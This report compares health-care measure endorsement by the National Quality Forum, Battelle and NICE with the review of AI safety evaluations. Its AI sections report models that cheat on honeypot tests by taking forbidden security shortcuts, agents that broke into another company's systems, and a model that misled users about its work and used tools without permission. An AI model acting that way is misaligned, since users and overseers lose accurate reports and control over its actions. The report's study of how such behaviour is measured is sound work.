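# Formal endorsement of AI safety evaluations before they guide decisions

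## What it means to endorse a measure

Endorsement is a formal finding by a review body that a measure or evaluation meets published criteria and is fit for a stated use. The best-known example is in American health care, where hospitals, clinicians and health plans receive scores on hundreds of quality measures. Each measure specifies how to compute a score from data about care. US law requires the federal health department to hire an organisation, called the "consensus-based entity", to review these measures and vote on whether to endorse them. The National Quality Forum, a non-profit, held that role until March 2023, and Battelle, a research contractor, has held it since.

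AI developers also use scores to make decisions. Before releasing a model, they run safety evaluations, which are tests or studies meant to show whether the model has dangerous abilities, harmful tendencies or adequate safeguards. No established body endorses these evaluations the way Battelle endorses hospital measures.

A typical hospital measure is the share of stroke patients who receive a clot-dissolving drug within an hour of arrival. The steward, the organisation that owns the measure and submits it for endorsement, has to specify exactly which patients count and when the hour starts. The measure excludes patients who arrive too late for the drug to help and those with a high risk of bleeding. A body that endorses the measure finds that this percentage is a sound way to tell better stroke care from worse, but makes no finding about any particular hospital.

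An AI counterpart is a test of how often a model cheats on its tasks. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, built one after AI agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that staff took very hard or impossible tasks and put a "honeypot" within the model's reach, which was a forbidden shortcut through the surrounding security systems. The score is the share of runs in which the model tries to use the shortcut. In runs that simulated the original evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so 56% of the time, and the newer Astra never did. Endorsing this test would mean finding that the percentage soundly measures a model's tendency to cheat, for some named purpose, regardless of how any particular model scores.

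### The terms reviewers use

The property a score is meant to measure is called its construct. In the hospital example the construct is quality of stroke care, and in the AI example it is the tendency to cheat. Constructs in AI are often vague. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "misinformation", which can refer to three different things: whether a model's statements are true, whether people believe them, and how far they spread. Testers can check the first from the model's output, but they need studies of human readers for the second and of whole information systems for the third.

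The same problem arises with honesty. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, publishes summaries of its own testing, in which two tests rank Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in opposite orders. In one, another AI model read about 4,100 simulated sessions and scored eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as lying, flattery and claiming to have finished undone work. Opus 5.5 did better on most of the eight. The other, a public test named MASK, pressures a model to say something it believes is false, and Sonnet 5.5 resisted more often. Both results could be correct, because "honesty" covers several properties. A reviewer would have to ask which of them a score measures.

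Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of its construct for a given use. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences rather than chance. A hospital with ten eligible stroke patients a year might treat seven of them on time one year and nine the next with no change in its care, so a ranking of small hospitals on this measure would mostly reflect chance. AI evaluation scores can also vary by chance, because a model can produce different outputs from the same input.

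A measure can be highly reliable without being valid. Suppose the stroke measure timed care from when a nurse opened the patient's chart instead of from when the patient arrived. The scores might be perfectly repeatable, but they would favour hospitals that are slow to open charts.

Feasibility is whether anyone can collect the data at acceptable cost and burden. For the stroke measure, that may mean paying staff to find two times of day in each record. AI tests used to be nearly free, and some older language benchmarks run on a laptop in a few hours. Weidinger and colleagues contrast these with HELM, a broad suite of tests from Stanford. Running HELM on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for access to commercial models, even with two companies waiving their charges, and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open models.

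Accountability use means using a score to reward, penalise, select or approve the party it measures, not only to help that party improve. This changes how people respond to the measure. A hospital whose income depends on its stroke score can treat patients faster, but it can also record more of them as ineligible. A developer that needs to pass a test can make its model more honest, or train it on something close to the test.

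### Endorsement, accreditation, audit and approval

People who call for "independent checks" on AI may have any of four acts in mind, and each has a different object.

| Act | Object of the judgement | Example in health care | Counterpart in AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsement | The test | Is on-time stroke treatment a sound measure of care? | Is the honeypot test a sound measure of cheating? |
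| Accreditation | The organisation that runs the test | Is this laboratory competent to analyse blood samples? | Is this testing company competent and independent enough to evaluate models? |
| Audit | The conduct and records of the party under scrutiny | Did the hospital report its stroke cases truthfully? | Did the developer run the tests it promised, and act on the results? |
| Approval | The product | May this drug go on sale? | May this model go on sale? |

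(American hospitals hold accreditation too, but that is a judgement of the hospital as a provider of care, not as a tester.)

Success at one of these does not guarantee success at the others. An accredited laboratory can carefully run a worthless test. An auditor can correctly confirm that a developer did everything its safety policy required, even if the policy required the wrong tests. And a model can do terribly on an endorsed test, since the test is meant to reveal poor results.

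Official writing on AI evaluation mostly concerns audit. NTIA's *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), part of a US Commerce Department agency's report on trust in AI, gives three purposes for evaluating a system: improving a company's internal processes, giving outsiders assurance and checking the company's claims. Checking claims is attractive because it can produce a yes-or-no finding, with consumer protection law to back it up. But an auditor who checks the claim "our model cheats in under 1% of runs" still needs a method for counting cheating, and somebody has to decide whether that method is sound. NTIA expected that evaluations would be needed before standards were ready, and concluded that evaluators would have to earn trust through their own criteria and methods in the meantime. Endorsement would give evaluators a way to have those criteria and methods judged.

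### Why validity belongs to a use

A score can be good evidence for one conclusion and poor evidence for another, so no test is valid in general. In Anthropic's review of misleading behaviour, for example, the reviewing model scores all eight behaviours in every session, including sessions where a given behaviour is unlikely to come up. Anthropic therefore advises that the scores are most useful for comparing models with each other. A researcher can use them to judge whether a new training method made Claude more honest, because both versions face the same sessions. They are too weak for a regulator to block the release of any model above a fixed score, because a different mix of sessions, with more or fewer occasions to mislead, would change the score even if the model stayed the same.

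OpenAI's honeypot test has similar limits. A gap between 56% and zero is strong evidence that Astra cheats less than GPT-5.6 Sol under those conditions, but much weaker evidence that Astra won't cheat for customers. OpenAI itself cautions that the figures describe behaviour in the test, with cyber safeguards off, and not normal use. The zero is also imprecise, because a model that makes no attempt in 100 runs could still have a true rate as high as about 3%, which is a lot of cheating for a product with millions of users. To block a release on this test, a regulator would want evidence that models which attempt honeypots in simulated security tasks also misbehave in ordinary office work. They may well do so, but the honeypot score alone cannot establish it.

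The demands on a measure also change with the model. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, Anthropic tested knowledge relevant to chemical and biological weapons with automated tests only, and left out the studies with human experts and participants because the model is not at the frontier. The automated tests only had to help show how Haiku 5.5 compared with stronger models that had already been assessed more fully, and it scored below Claude Opus 5 on them. The same tests would be weak evidence for clearing a model more capable than any before it.

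A test can become unfit for a use when models outgrow it. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of offensive security skill. OpenAI worried about contamination, meaning the answers might have been in the model's training data, so its staff built a new version from more recent material and added assessments led by human experts before drawing a conclusion.

How much evidence a decision needs also depends on how serious a mistake would be. In early August 2026, before that work was complete, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its "critical" level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company expanded its testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements. An inconclusive result was enough to justify the pause, because a pause is easy to reverse.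 A useful endorsement would need to specify the measure's use in about this much detail, for example by stating that it is fit to trigger a pause but not to clear a release.

### Evaluations that already decide releases

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the Astra model described above. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model had been due in October and was withheld because researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

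The bar concerned alignment, roughly how closely a model follows what people want of it. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra had regressed from its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive, not always telling users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. But it was better than earlier OpenAI models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks unaided.

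OpenAI dropped a finished model because of tests for deception and overreach, which are similar to the cheating example. If the tests were sound, they kept a less trustworthy model from a very large number of people. If they were not, OpenAI discarded a good model or, more worryingly, its next model may pass the same tests without deserving to. OpenAI ran the tests and set the passing standard, and the process did not require an outside body to confirm that the tests were fit for that decision.

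Most evaluations have less visible effects, such as determining which safeguards a model carries. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, the testing report that accompanies the model, Anthropic treats the model as having "CB-1" capabilities. Anthropic defines a CB-1 model as one that could substantially help a person with only basic technical training produce existing kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Models at this level ship with automated filters that detect and block such requests. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic added broader safeguards that also restrict some legitimate biology research, although it found that the model stays below the higher threshold, which concerns new weapons. Errors in either direction are harmful, since a missed danger could help a poisoner and a false alarm hinders biologists' work.

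In the system card for Opus 5, Anthropic also concludes that the model does not cross its threshold for automating AI research, partly because it judges that Opus 5 is not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers. That judgement draws on a whole body of evidence, so endorsing the tests that fed into it would leave the judgement itself unreviewed.

A bad evaluation result can also keep a model from OpenAI's own staff before any release. The company's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use". Weidinger and colleagues found that fixed benchmarks inform purchasing guidelines and public policy as well as release criteria, but they consider such benchmarks a poor guide to how systems perform and how safe they are once people use them.

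### What supporters and opponents expect

Supporters of endorsement expect that fewer important decisions will rest on bad tests. A steward who has to write down the construct, the evidence and the intended use will notice gaps that a busy company can overlook, and reviewers with no launch date to meet will notice more. Weidinger and colleagues argue more broadly that evaluation needs institutions, and point to the US Food and Drug Administration and the federal road safety agency. These precedents only partly support endorsement, because the drug regulator built its reputation through testing, and the road agency through enforced standards, monitoring and the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres. Neither record shows what a body achieves when its main power is to vote on whether a test is sound.

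Opponents expect capture, delay and false assurance. Capture means that parties with a stake in the review body's decisions control or unduly influence it, which is hard to avoid when so much of the field's expertise is inside the companies. Weidinger and colleagues' paper itself lists staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic as authors alongside academics. A committee that took six months over each test would also have been too slow to contribute when OpenAI assessed Astra. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the critical level, less than four weeks after announcing that it could not rule this out, and part of the evidence came from a test that its staff had built that summer. Opponents also worry that the public, and perhaps legislators, will take "endorsed test" to mean "safe model", so that a weak test does more harm if it is endorsed than if it is not.

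Supporters and critics of formal endorsement disagree about whether a review body can recognise a bad test, and whether it can do so while the test is still in use. Few on either side would defend letting a bad test decide whether a model goes on sale.

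## How health care bodies review a measure, step by step

The Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act of 2008 requires the health department to hire a consensus-based entity. Medicare is the federal health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), part of the health department, runs it.

Section 1890 of the Social Security Act, which the Social Security Administration publishes as *Contract with a Consensus-Based Entity Regarding Performance Measurement*, sets the terms of the entity's contract. Before endorsing a measure, the entity must consider factors including whether the measure is evidence-based, reliable, valid and feasible to collect. It must also update endorsed measures as evidence changes and retire obsolete ones. The entity must be a private non-profit, and its board must include health plans and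 care providers, consumers, and the employers and others who pay for care. It must work openly and take public comments.

Congress left most of the procedure to the entity. Section 1890 sets no voting threshold, committee size or deadline for a decision, so the two organisations that have held the contract could adopt quite different rules.

A coalition of public and private leaders created the National Quality Forum in 1999, after a national advisory commission had called for such an organisation, according to the Forum's *Committee Guidebook for the NQF Measure Endorsement Process* (2021). The Forum endorsed its first measures in 2002, six years before Congress gave endorsement an official role, and later built up a portfolio of more than 550.

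CMS has to award the contract by competition, and the Forum lost it in February 2023. Battelle took over on 27 March, according to the National Quality Forum's *Measuring Performance*. Open Minds' *Battelle Awarded $53 Million From CMS To Support Health Care Performance Improvement* reported that the new contract runs until February 2028. Battelle already worked for CMS, managing the system that supports measure developers. In August 2023 the Forum was about to become part of the Joint Commission, a large accreditor of hospitals, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *NQF Loses National Contract (February 2023); Absorbed by Joint Commission* (2023).

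### From the steward to the committee

Suppose a medical society owns the stroke measure described earlier and wants Battelle to endorse it in the cycle that began in October 2026.

The society first has to qualify. Any measure that a government body doesn't own needs a steward, and a first-time steward signs a five-year agreement. The measure must also be meant for accountability, such as public reporting or payment. A new measure doesn't have to be in use yet, but the steward needs a plan to use it soon. A hospital that times its stroke care only to improve it doesn't need endorsement, and the Forum refused to consider measures meant only for improvement.

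By 1 October the society files an "intent to submit", a notice with basic information such as the measure's specifications and whether it scores hospitals or individual doctors. Battelle then has a month to offer technical help before the full submission is due on 1 November. The full submission contains evidence that the measure matters, test results and the intended use. CMS advises stewards to justify every exclusion, so for the stroke measure the society would have to explain why patients who arrive too late for the drug don't count. CMS also advises stewards to discuss any controversy about the underlying science and to include pilot data, even if the data don't meet all the testing requirements.

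The society should also look for competing measures. If another organisation already measures time to the same drug but counts from when the ambulance arrives at the patient's home, hospitals might have to collect two slightly different times. The committee can ask both stewards for a plan to align their definitions.

Battelle's staff check that the submission is complete and write a preliminary assessment, which the society can review for factual errors. Members of the public can send written comments or speak at a "listening session", and Battelle's committees see these comments before they vote. The Forum also took comments after its committee had drafted a recommendation, so critics could respond to the committee's reasoning and the committee could change its mind.

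### Who advises and who votes

Battelle has five endorsement committees, and the stroke measure would probably go to the one for acute events, chronic disease, surgery and behavioural health. Battelle created a network for this work, the Partnership for Quality Measurement, whose *Endorsement & Maintenance* describes committees of up to 60 people. Each committee has an advisory group of 35–40 and a recommendation group of 20–25, and only the recommendation group votes.

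Members of the endorsement committees include patients, carers, clinicians, purchasers of care and researchers. Anyone can join the network free of charge and nominate themselves for a committee. The committees have no seats for organisations, according to the Partnership for Quality Measurement's *Get Involved*, so a hospital association can't send a delegate to vote on its behalf. Someone who belongs to the network through an association can still serve on a committee as an individual.

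The advisory group would discuss the stroke measure in early December and pass its questions and criticisms to the recommendation group, which would meet in late January or February. Before that meeting, each voting member writes an independent review of the measure against Battelle's criteria, rating each part of the submission as met, not met but fixable, or not met. The society attends the meeting to explain the measure and answer questions, and then the group votes.

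Committee members serve for three years, the first two in the advisory group and the last in the recommendation group, which votes. Voters therefore have some experience of reviewing measures, but almost the whole voting group probably changes every year. A steward who returns five years later will usually face different voters, who may disagree with their predecessors about what is good enough.

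### Four outcomes and a 75% threshold

CMS lists four possible decisions:

| Outcome | Applies to | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Endorsed | New and existing measures | At least 75% of the committee agree to endorse |
| Endorsed with conditions | New and existing measures | At least 75% agree that the measure meets the criteria, but the committee wants something addressed by the next review |
| Not endorsed | New measures | At least 75% agree not to endorse, or the committee reaches no 75% agreement |
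| Endorsement removed | Existing measures | At least 75% agree to remove it, the steward gives the measure up or stops responding, or the measure no longer shows a useful gap in performance |

A divided vote therefore has the same result as a vote against endorsement. If 60% of members support the stroke measure and 40% oppose it, neither side reaches 75%, and the measure is not endorsed. CMS attaches the same note to the removal of existing endorsements, which suggests that a divided vote can also end an endorsement.

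The committee can endorse a measure that still needs work by attaching conditions. It might endorse the stroke measure but ask for better evidence from small hospitals. Battelle's committees are supposed to set only conditions that the steward can meet by the next review. If the society hasn't met them by then, it has to explain why, and the committee can remove the endorsement if it doesn't accept the explanation. Conditional endorsement is the most common outcome. CMS's *Report to Congress* (2026) lists 33 conditional endorsements among the 59 measures that committees reviewed in fiscal year 2025.

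The Forum used a lower threshold but held more votes. A standing committee of 20–25 people voted on each "must-pass" criterion and then on the measure overall, and each vote needed more than 60% in favour to pass. If the result was too close, the committee recorded "consensus not reached" and voted again after public comment. Another body, the Consensus Standards Approval Committee, made the final decision, which also required more than 60% in favour (CMS, *National Quality Forum Measure Endorsement Review Process*, 2019).

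Suppose 16 of 22 voters support the stroke measure. That is 73%, which is too low for Battelle's committee to endorse it. The same vote would have passed comfortably in the Forum's approval committee.

| Rule | Votes needed from 22 | Opponents needed to block | Result with 16 in favour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battelle: 75% or more | 17 | 6 | Fails |
| Forum's approval committee: more than 60% | 14 | 9 | Passes |
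| Simple majority | 12 | 11 | Passes |

But the Forum's process was stricter in some cases, because its rule made it harder for a measure's strengths to make up for a serious weakness. Suppose 17 of the 22 members like the stroke measure overall, but only 13 think it is scientifically sound. Battelle's committee could endorse it if members with doubts about the science still voted in favour. The Forum's standing committee would not have recommended it, because scientific soundness was a must-pass criterion and 13 out of 22 is only 59%.

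### Who gains from a minority veto

Under the 75% rule, six people can block a measure that sixteen support. This mostly helps those who want less measurement. Hospitals are less likely to have to report a new measure if it is blocked, and an existing measure loses its endorsement if its renewal is blocked. Either result suits a hospital that expects a bad score or dislikes the paperwork, and may also benefit the owner of a competing measure.

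A veto often hurts patients and insurers who wanted to use the measure to compare hospitals, but they can use the veto too. Six patients can stop a measure they think is meaningless, and six statisticians can stop one if they have found an error that their colleagues don't understand. If endorsement took only a simple majority, the other members could ignore these objections.

The argument for a high threshold is that a new measure creates work for many people. CMS gives this reason in its separate reviews of which measures belong in Medicare programmes. In those reviews, advisers need more than 50% agreement to recommend keeping a measure, since keeping it adds no new burden, and a higher level to recommend adding one. The reasoning seems sound, but Battelle's 75% threshold for endorsement applies to both new and existing measures.

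A veto also gives doubters bargaining power. Members who could block a measure may agree to support it if the steward must fix a problem before the next review. This may be one reason committees attach conditions so often, although the totals alone don't show how many of those measures would have failed without conditions.

A similar rule for AI safety evaluations could block either weak or demanding tests. On a committee of 22, six sceptical researchers could stop a company from winning endorsement for an easy test that its models would pass, but six people sympathetic to the companies could also stop a demanding test proposed by outside researchers. The threshold's effect would depend on who submitted the tests and who sat on the committee.

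### Appeals and renewal

An appeals period follows the vote, and Battelle then closes the cycle with a technical report. The process takes about six months. Under the Forum, any interested party had 30 days to appeal an endorsement, and a board of Forum directors and former committee members made the final decision. A developer whose measure had failed could ask for reconsideration if it believed the committee had misapplied the criteria or failed to follow the procedure.

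If Battelle endorsed the stroke measure in early 2027, the society would have to submit a status report in 2030, stating whether the specifications need to change, and a full application for renewal in 2032. It could ask to postpone the full review by up to a year, unless more than six years had passed since the last endorsement. Stewards now have longer between full reviews than they did under the Forum, which reviewed measures about every three years.

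The society would have to report any change to the measure immediately, and Battelle reviews the measure early if the change materially affects its original concept or logic. Starting the clock when a nurse opens the patient's chart, instead of at arrival, would presumably lead to an early review, but adding a new billing code for the same drug probably would not.

Committees can also remove an endorsement because a measure has succeeded. If nearly every hospital gives the drug on time, the score no longer separates good hospitals from bad ones, and collecting it may not be worth the effort. The Forum had a "reserve status" that kept such measures available for occasional monitoring. It also had a "trial use" status for some electronic measures, so developers could implement and test them before seeking endorsement. Battelle no longer uses either status, according to the Partnership for Quality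 Measurement.

### Why an endorsed measure may never be used

CMS decides separately from endorsement whether to use a measure in a Medicare programme, after an annual review required by a different section of the Social Security Act, 1890A. Battelle organises both processes. The endorsement committee considers whether the stroke measure is sound in general, while the committee in the annual review considers whether it suits a particular programme, such as one that adjusts payments to hospitals.

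CMS's *Get a Clue About Measure Reviews* (2024) describes the calendar. Stewards send candidate measures to CMS by about May, and its staff spend the summer considering which might fill a gap. The health department and the president's executive office check the draft list in the autumn, and CMS publishes it by 1 December. Battelle's advisers then have until 1 February to give their recommendations. They sit on three committees of about 60 people each, covering hospitals, clinicians, and long-term and post-acute care. Unlike the endorsement committees, these can include representatives of organisations.

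CMS then proposes the measures it wants through the normal federal rulemaking process. In the 2025 round, the advisers considered 24 measures for 17 programmes. They might well support the stroke measure for hospitals with emergency departments and reject it for rehabilitation centres, which rarely treat a stroke in its first hours. Neither recommendation would affect the measure's endorsement.

Medicare may also adopt measures that nobody has endorsed. Section 1890 accounts for this by requiring the entity to collect views on measures that the department uses or wants to use but that the entity has never considered for endorsement. CMS uses endorsed measures "to the extent feasible" and will consider others that meet its criteria. A steward can therefore take a measure directly to CMS without going through Battelle's endorsement process.

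Kim Rawlings, who leads the review for CMS, said in 2024 that measures on the annual list had often not been through endorsement. She said the committees then tend to spend their time on whether the measure is reliable and valid, instead of whether it suits the programme. Skipping endorsement therefore leaves the scientific questions to people who have a different job and only two months to do it.

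An endorsement vote doesn't bind Medicare, but other organisations rely on it and can make endorsement a requirement. CMS reports that commercial insurers and ratings agencies look at endorsement status when they choose measures. NCQA, which accredits health plans, told organisations in one of its programmes in 2024 that they could take only measures marked "Endorsed" from Battelle's database. The same could happen with AI safety evaluations if insurers or large customers accepted only endorsed tests.

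CMS can later drop a measure that Battelle still endorses. Each year, advisers review measures already in Medicare programmes, and they considered 21 in 2025.

### How England does it

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which also writes clinical guidelines for the health service, instead develops its own measures, called indicators, many of which concern general practitioners (GPs). NICE (2014) describes the procedure in a process guide. NICE has since made minor changes to the guide, most recently in January 2026, according to its *Update information*.

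| | Battelle | NICE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who proposes a measure? | Its steward | NICE, following priorities agreed with NHS England and the UK's governments |
| Who writes and tests it? | The steward or a developer | NICE and a contractor |
| Who decides? | A recommendation group of 20–25 | NICE's executive, advised by a committee that normally has 16 voting members |
| How does the committee decide? | A vote with a 75% threshold | Discussion until members agree, with a simple majority vote in exceptional cases |
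| Is a pilot compulsory? | No, but the steward submits test results | No, but every indicator undergoes some testing |
| When is the next full review? | After five years | On a date set for each indicator, or when the underlying guidance changes |

NICE tests every indicator for feasibility and acceptability, but the kind of test depends on how people will use the indicator and whether a similar one already exists. Staff may analyse existing data, hold a workshop with patients and experts, or run a pilot in about 30 GP practices. NICE also holds a four-week public consultation to ask about unintended consequences and obstacles to using the indicator. Any interested organisation except a tobacco company can register as a stakeholder.

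Members of the Indicator Advisory Committee are independent of NICE, and their role is advisory. NICE's *Indicator Advisory Committee Terms of Reference and Standing Orders* (2024) require the chair to consider, before calling a vote, whether another meeting might produce agreement. If the committee votes, the ballot is anonymous and the chair can break a tie. Six members can't block a recommendation that the other ten support, although they may be able to prolong the discussion.

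In March 2026, for example, the committee considered two indicators that NHS England, which runs the health service, had suggested to reduce the use of antibiotics for acne. One would measure how many patients taking lymecycline, an antibiotic, also had a prescription for a cream or other treatment applied to the skin. GP practices were already piloting both indicators. The committee noticed that some patients buy these creams without a prescription, so a practice could give good advice and still score badly. It sent the indicators to public consultation and to testing on a large database of patient records, with results due in June. NICE's *Indicator Advisory Committee meeting minutes* (2026) record the discussion.

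At the same meeting, the committee considered a proposal from antibiotic specialists at NHS England and the health ministry to count how many people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, received fewer than three courses of certain antibiotics in a year. The committee found no reliable way to tell from the records whether a doctor had prescribed an antibiotic for the lung disease or for something else. Some patients also keep a supply at home in case they get worse, so a prescription doesn't prove that they took the drug. Members concluded that the indicator was unlikely to add value and could distort prescribing data, so NICE did not simply approve this request from the health service.

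The committee also changed the stated use of two existing indicators about advice on alcohol. Individual GP practices probably had too few eligible patients for adequate scores in the Quality and Outcomes Framework, the national scheme that links some of practices' pay to performance. NICE therefore kept the indicators, but only for use outside the scheme. None of Battelle's four outcomes is quite like this, although a committee could attach conditions.

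Unlike a body such as Battelle, NICE can write a measure itself when nobody submits a good one. If no steward submits a good measure of stroke care, for example, Battelle can report the gap to Congress, but its committees have nothing to vote on. The disadvantage of NICE's approach is that NICE's staff help to draft and test the indicators that its own executive then approves. The independent committee and the public consultation provide some protection, and the committee can also assess other organisations' indicators against the same criteria.

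In England, NHS England, rather than NICE, negotiates the content of the payment scheme with the British Medical Association's committee of GPs. The doctors whose work NICE's indicators measure therefore have a direct say in which indicators affect their pay.

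## The tests a measure must pass: evidence, reliability, validity and feasibility

Battelle's committee members rate a measure against published criteria before they vote. The most detailed account of such criteria is still the National Quality Forum's *Measure Evaluation Criteria and Guidance for Evaluating Measures for Endorsement* (2021), which predates Battelle's contract. The Forum's committees applied five criteria in a fixed order and stopped if a measure failed a must-pass criterion, so they didn't spend time on the statistics of an unneeded measure.

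Battelle has kept most of this. CMS lists importance, scientific acceptability, feasibility, and usability and use, plus an optional criterion on equity. Comparison with competing measures is no longer a separate criterion. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* (White, Goetz and colleagues, 2026) describes how two measures went through Battelle's process in 2025. It reports that new measures are tested only for importance, scientific acceptability and feasibility. The maintenance review adds use, usability and "closing care gaps", which appears to have replaced equity.

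| Criterion | What reviewers ask | Forum, 2021 | Battelle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Importance | Does evidence link the measure to better health, and do providers fall short? | Must pass | From first endorsement |
| Scientific acceptability | Are the scores reliable and valid? | Must pass on both | From first endorsement |
| Feasibility | Can providers collect the data without undue burden? | Rated, but not must-pass | From first endorsement |
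| Usability and use | Does anyone use the scores, and does care improve? | Use is must-pass at maintenance; usability is not | From maintenance |
| Competing measures | Is there a better measure of the same thing? | Considered last | Not a separate criterion |

### Importance: evidence and a gap

The evidence has to connect what the measure counts to patients' health. For the stroke measure, that means studies showing that patients who receive the clot-dissolving drug do better. The Forum's reviewers rated a body of studies on its quantity, its quality and how well the results agreed. As a rough guide, they rated quantity as high for five or more studies, moderate for two to four and low for one. They gave the highest quality rating to randomised trials of exactly what the measure counts.

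The steward also has to defend any cut-off, because trials can show that the drug works without showing that an hour is the right limit. The Forum asked for evidence on the time limit itself and, if there was little, considered customary standards.

Care usually involves several steps, such as assessing a patient, choosing a treatment and giving it. The Forum told stewards to measure the step with the strongest link to health. Stroke patients with a documented assessment would be easy to count, but an assessment helps only if treatment follows.

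Measures of outcomes, such as the share of heart attack patients who die within 30 days, had to pass an easier test. The steward needed data linking the outcome to at least one thing that providers can do, such as giving aspirin. If no such data existed, wide variation between providers could serve as evidence, as long as the results covered many providers and weren't systematically biased. Bias is hard to avoid, because hospitals that admit sicker patients tend to have higher death rates.

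Importance also requires a gap in performance, meaning that scores vary considerably between providers or groups of patients, or are poor overall. If every hospital treated 60% of its stroke patients on time, the measure could still pass, because they could all do better. The Forum was willing to keep measures of deaths and serious safety events even where these were already rare, because it is unclear how much rarer they could become.

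At maintenance reviews, the Forum paid less attention to evidence and more to the gap. If the steward attested that the evidence hadn't changed, the committee could accept the earlier rating without a vote, but the steward still had to supply current scores. This saved time, but it relied on stewards to report unwelcome new studies even though they usually want to keep their measures.

### Reliability: how much of a score is chance

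A reliable measure needs a precise specification, because hospitals that start the clock at different moments produce scores that nobody can compare. Testers can then check the data, for example by having two people read the same records and counting how often they agree. They can also check the scores, by estimating how much of the variation between hospitals is real. The usual formula for reliability, R, is:

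R = between-hospital variance / (between-hospital variance + within-hospital variance / n)

Here n is the number of patients per hospital. Between-hospital variance is how much the hospitals truly differ. Within-hospital variance is how much results differ among patients in the same hospital, and dividing it by n gives the chance error in the hospital's score.

Suppose hospitals give a stroke drug on time to 80% of patients on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between hospitals. The between-hospital variance is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025. Each patient either gets the drug on time or doesn't, so the within-hospital variance is about 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With 50 patients per hospital, the reliability R is 0.0025 / (0.0025 + 0.16 / 50), or about 0.44, so more than half of the variation in scores is due to chance. With 200 patients per hospital, R is about 0.76.

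The last column of the table gives the share of hospitals whose scores would put them on the wrong side of the average, assuming true quality and chance errors both follow a bell curve.

| Patients per hospital | Reliability | Hospitals on the wrong side of the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.14 | 38% |
| 50 | 0.44 | 27% |
| 96 | 0.60 | 22% |
| 150 | 0.70 | 18% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 16% |
| 576 | 0.90 | 10% |

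Reliability also falls when hospitals become more alike. If the standard deviation shrank from 5 points to 2 while the average stayed at 80%, R with 200 patients would drop from 0.76 to 0.33, even though the data would be as accurate as before.

The same measure can therefore be reliable for one hospital and unreliable for another. Geppert and Pickering (2024), both of Battelle, make this point in their training session *From Research to Reality* and give a reliability of 0.6 as the threshold for endorsement. They apply the threshold to individual hospitals and object to summarising a measure by its median reliability, because high reliability at some hospitals doesn't make up for low reliability at others.

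Their example is a measure of deaths among surgical patients who develop complications, which covered 2,055 hospitals. Its mean reliability was 0.70, but 51% of the hospitals were below 0.6. The least reliable tenth, with about 77 patients each, averaged 0.26, and the most reliable tenth, with about 2,100 patients each, averaged 0.89. (A plain average of the ten groups is only about 0.57, so the 0.70 must come from some other calculation, which the slides don't explain.)

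Battelle's 2026 draft guidebook for the annual review of Medicare programme measures sets a more specific rule that at least 70% of the tested providers should have a reliability above 0.6. The surgical measure would fail this rule. NAACOS (2026), an association of nearly 500 provider groups whose Medicare payments depend on their scores, considers the rule too lax and wants at least 0.7 for every provider.

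NAACOS's members have an obvious interest in fewer measures, but they have a point about fairness, since a provider can lose money by chance. Raising the standard from 0.6 to 0.7 in the stroke example reduces the share of hospitals on the wrong side of the average from 22% to 18%, but each hospital then needs 150 patients instead of 96. Small hospitals would drop out, and their patients would have no score to look at. *Comparing methods for assessing the reliability of health care quality measures* notes that researchers still disagree about how much reliability is enough for various uses.

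Pooling three years of data makes a measure more reliable by tripling the number of patients, but the score then partly describes care from three years ago. Geppert and Pickering would accept low reliability for events that should never happen, because even one case is informative. They also argue that an unreliable measure is usually better than none. That argument is more convincing for a patient, who has to choose a hospital anyway, than for Medicare, which can decline to impose a penalty.

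The National Quality Forum was less strict about reliability than its must-pass rule suggests. For simple measures, a steward could test the reliability of either the data or the scores, and could skip that test after showing that the data were valid for individual patients. A committee could therefore endorse the stroke measure on proof that hospitals record times correctly, even though the score of a hospital with ten patients would be mostly chance. The Forum preferred stewards to test the reliability of the scores themselves by the first maintenance review.

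### Validity: expert judgement, data checks and links to quality

Face validity is expert judgement that a measure looks right. The Forum wanted named experts and a systematic process. The experts had to say whether scores could distinguish good care from poor, and the steward had to report any disagreement among them. This evidence is easy to gather, but experts can't tell from a specification how hospitals will fill in the records. A panel could approve the stroke measure without learning that busy emergency departments enter arrival times late.

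Checking the data against a more authoritative source can reveal such errors. Usually, trained reviewers read the full charts of a sample of patients and compare their findings with the measure's. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the measure catches, and specificity is the share of other patients that it leaves out. The Forum required separate results for the patients counted as successes, the eligible patients and the excluded patients. Otherwise, errors in one group might cancel out errors in another and make the overall percentage look right.

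Accurate data can still describe something unimportant, so a steward can also test whether the scores track other signs of quality. If the stroke measure works, hospitals with high scores should have fewer patients left disabled. The Forum asked stewards to state the direction and strength of the relationship they expected and then report whether they found it.

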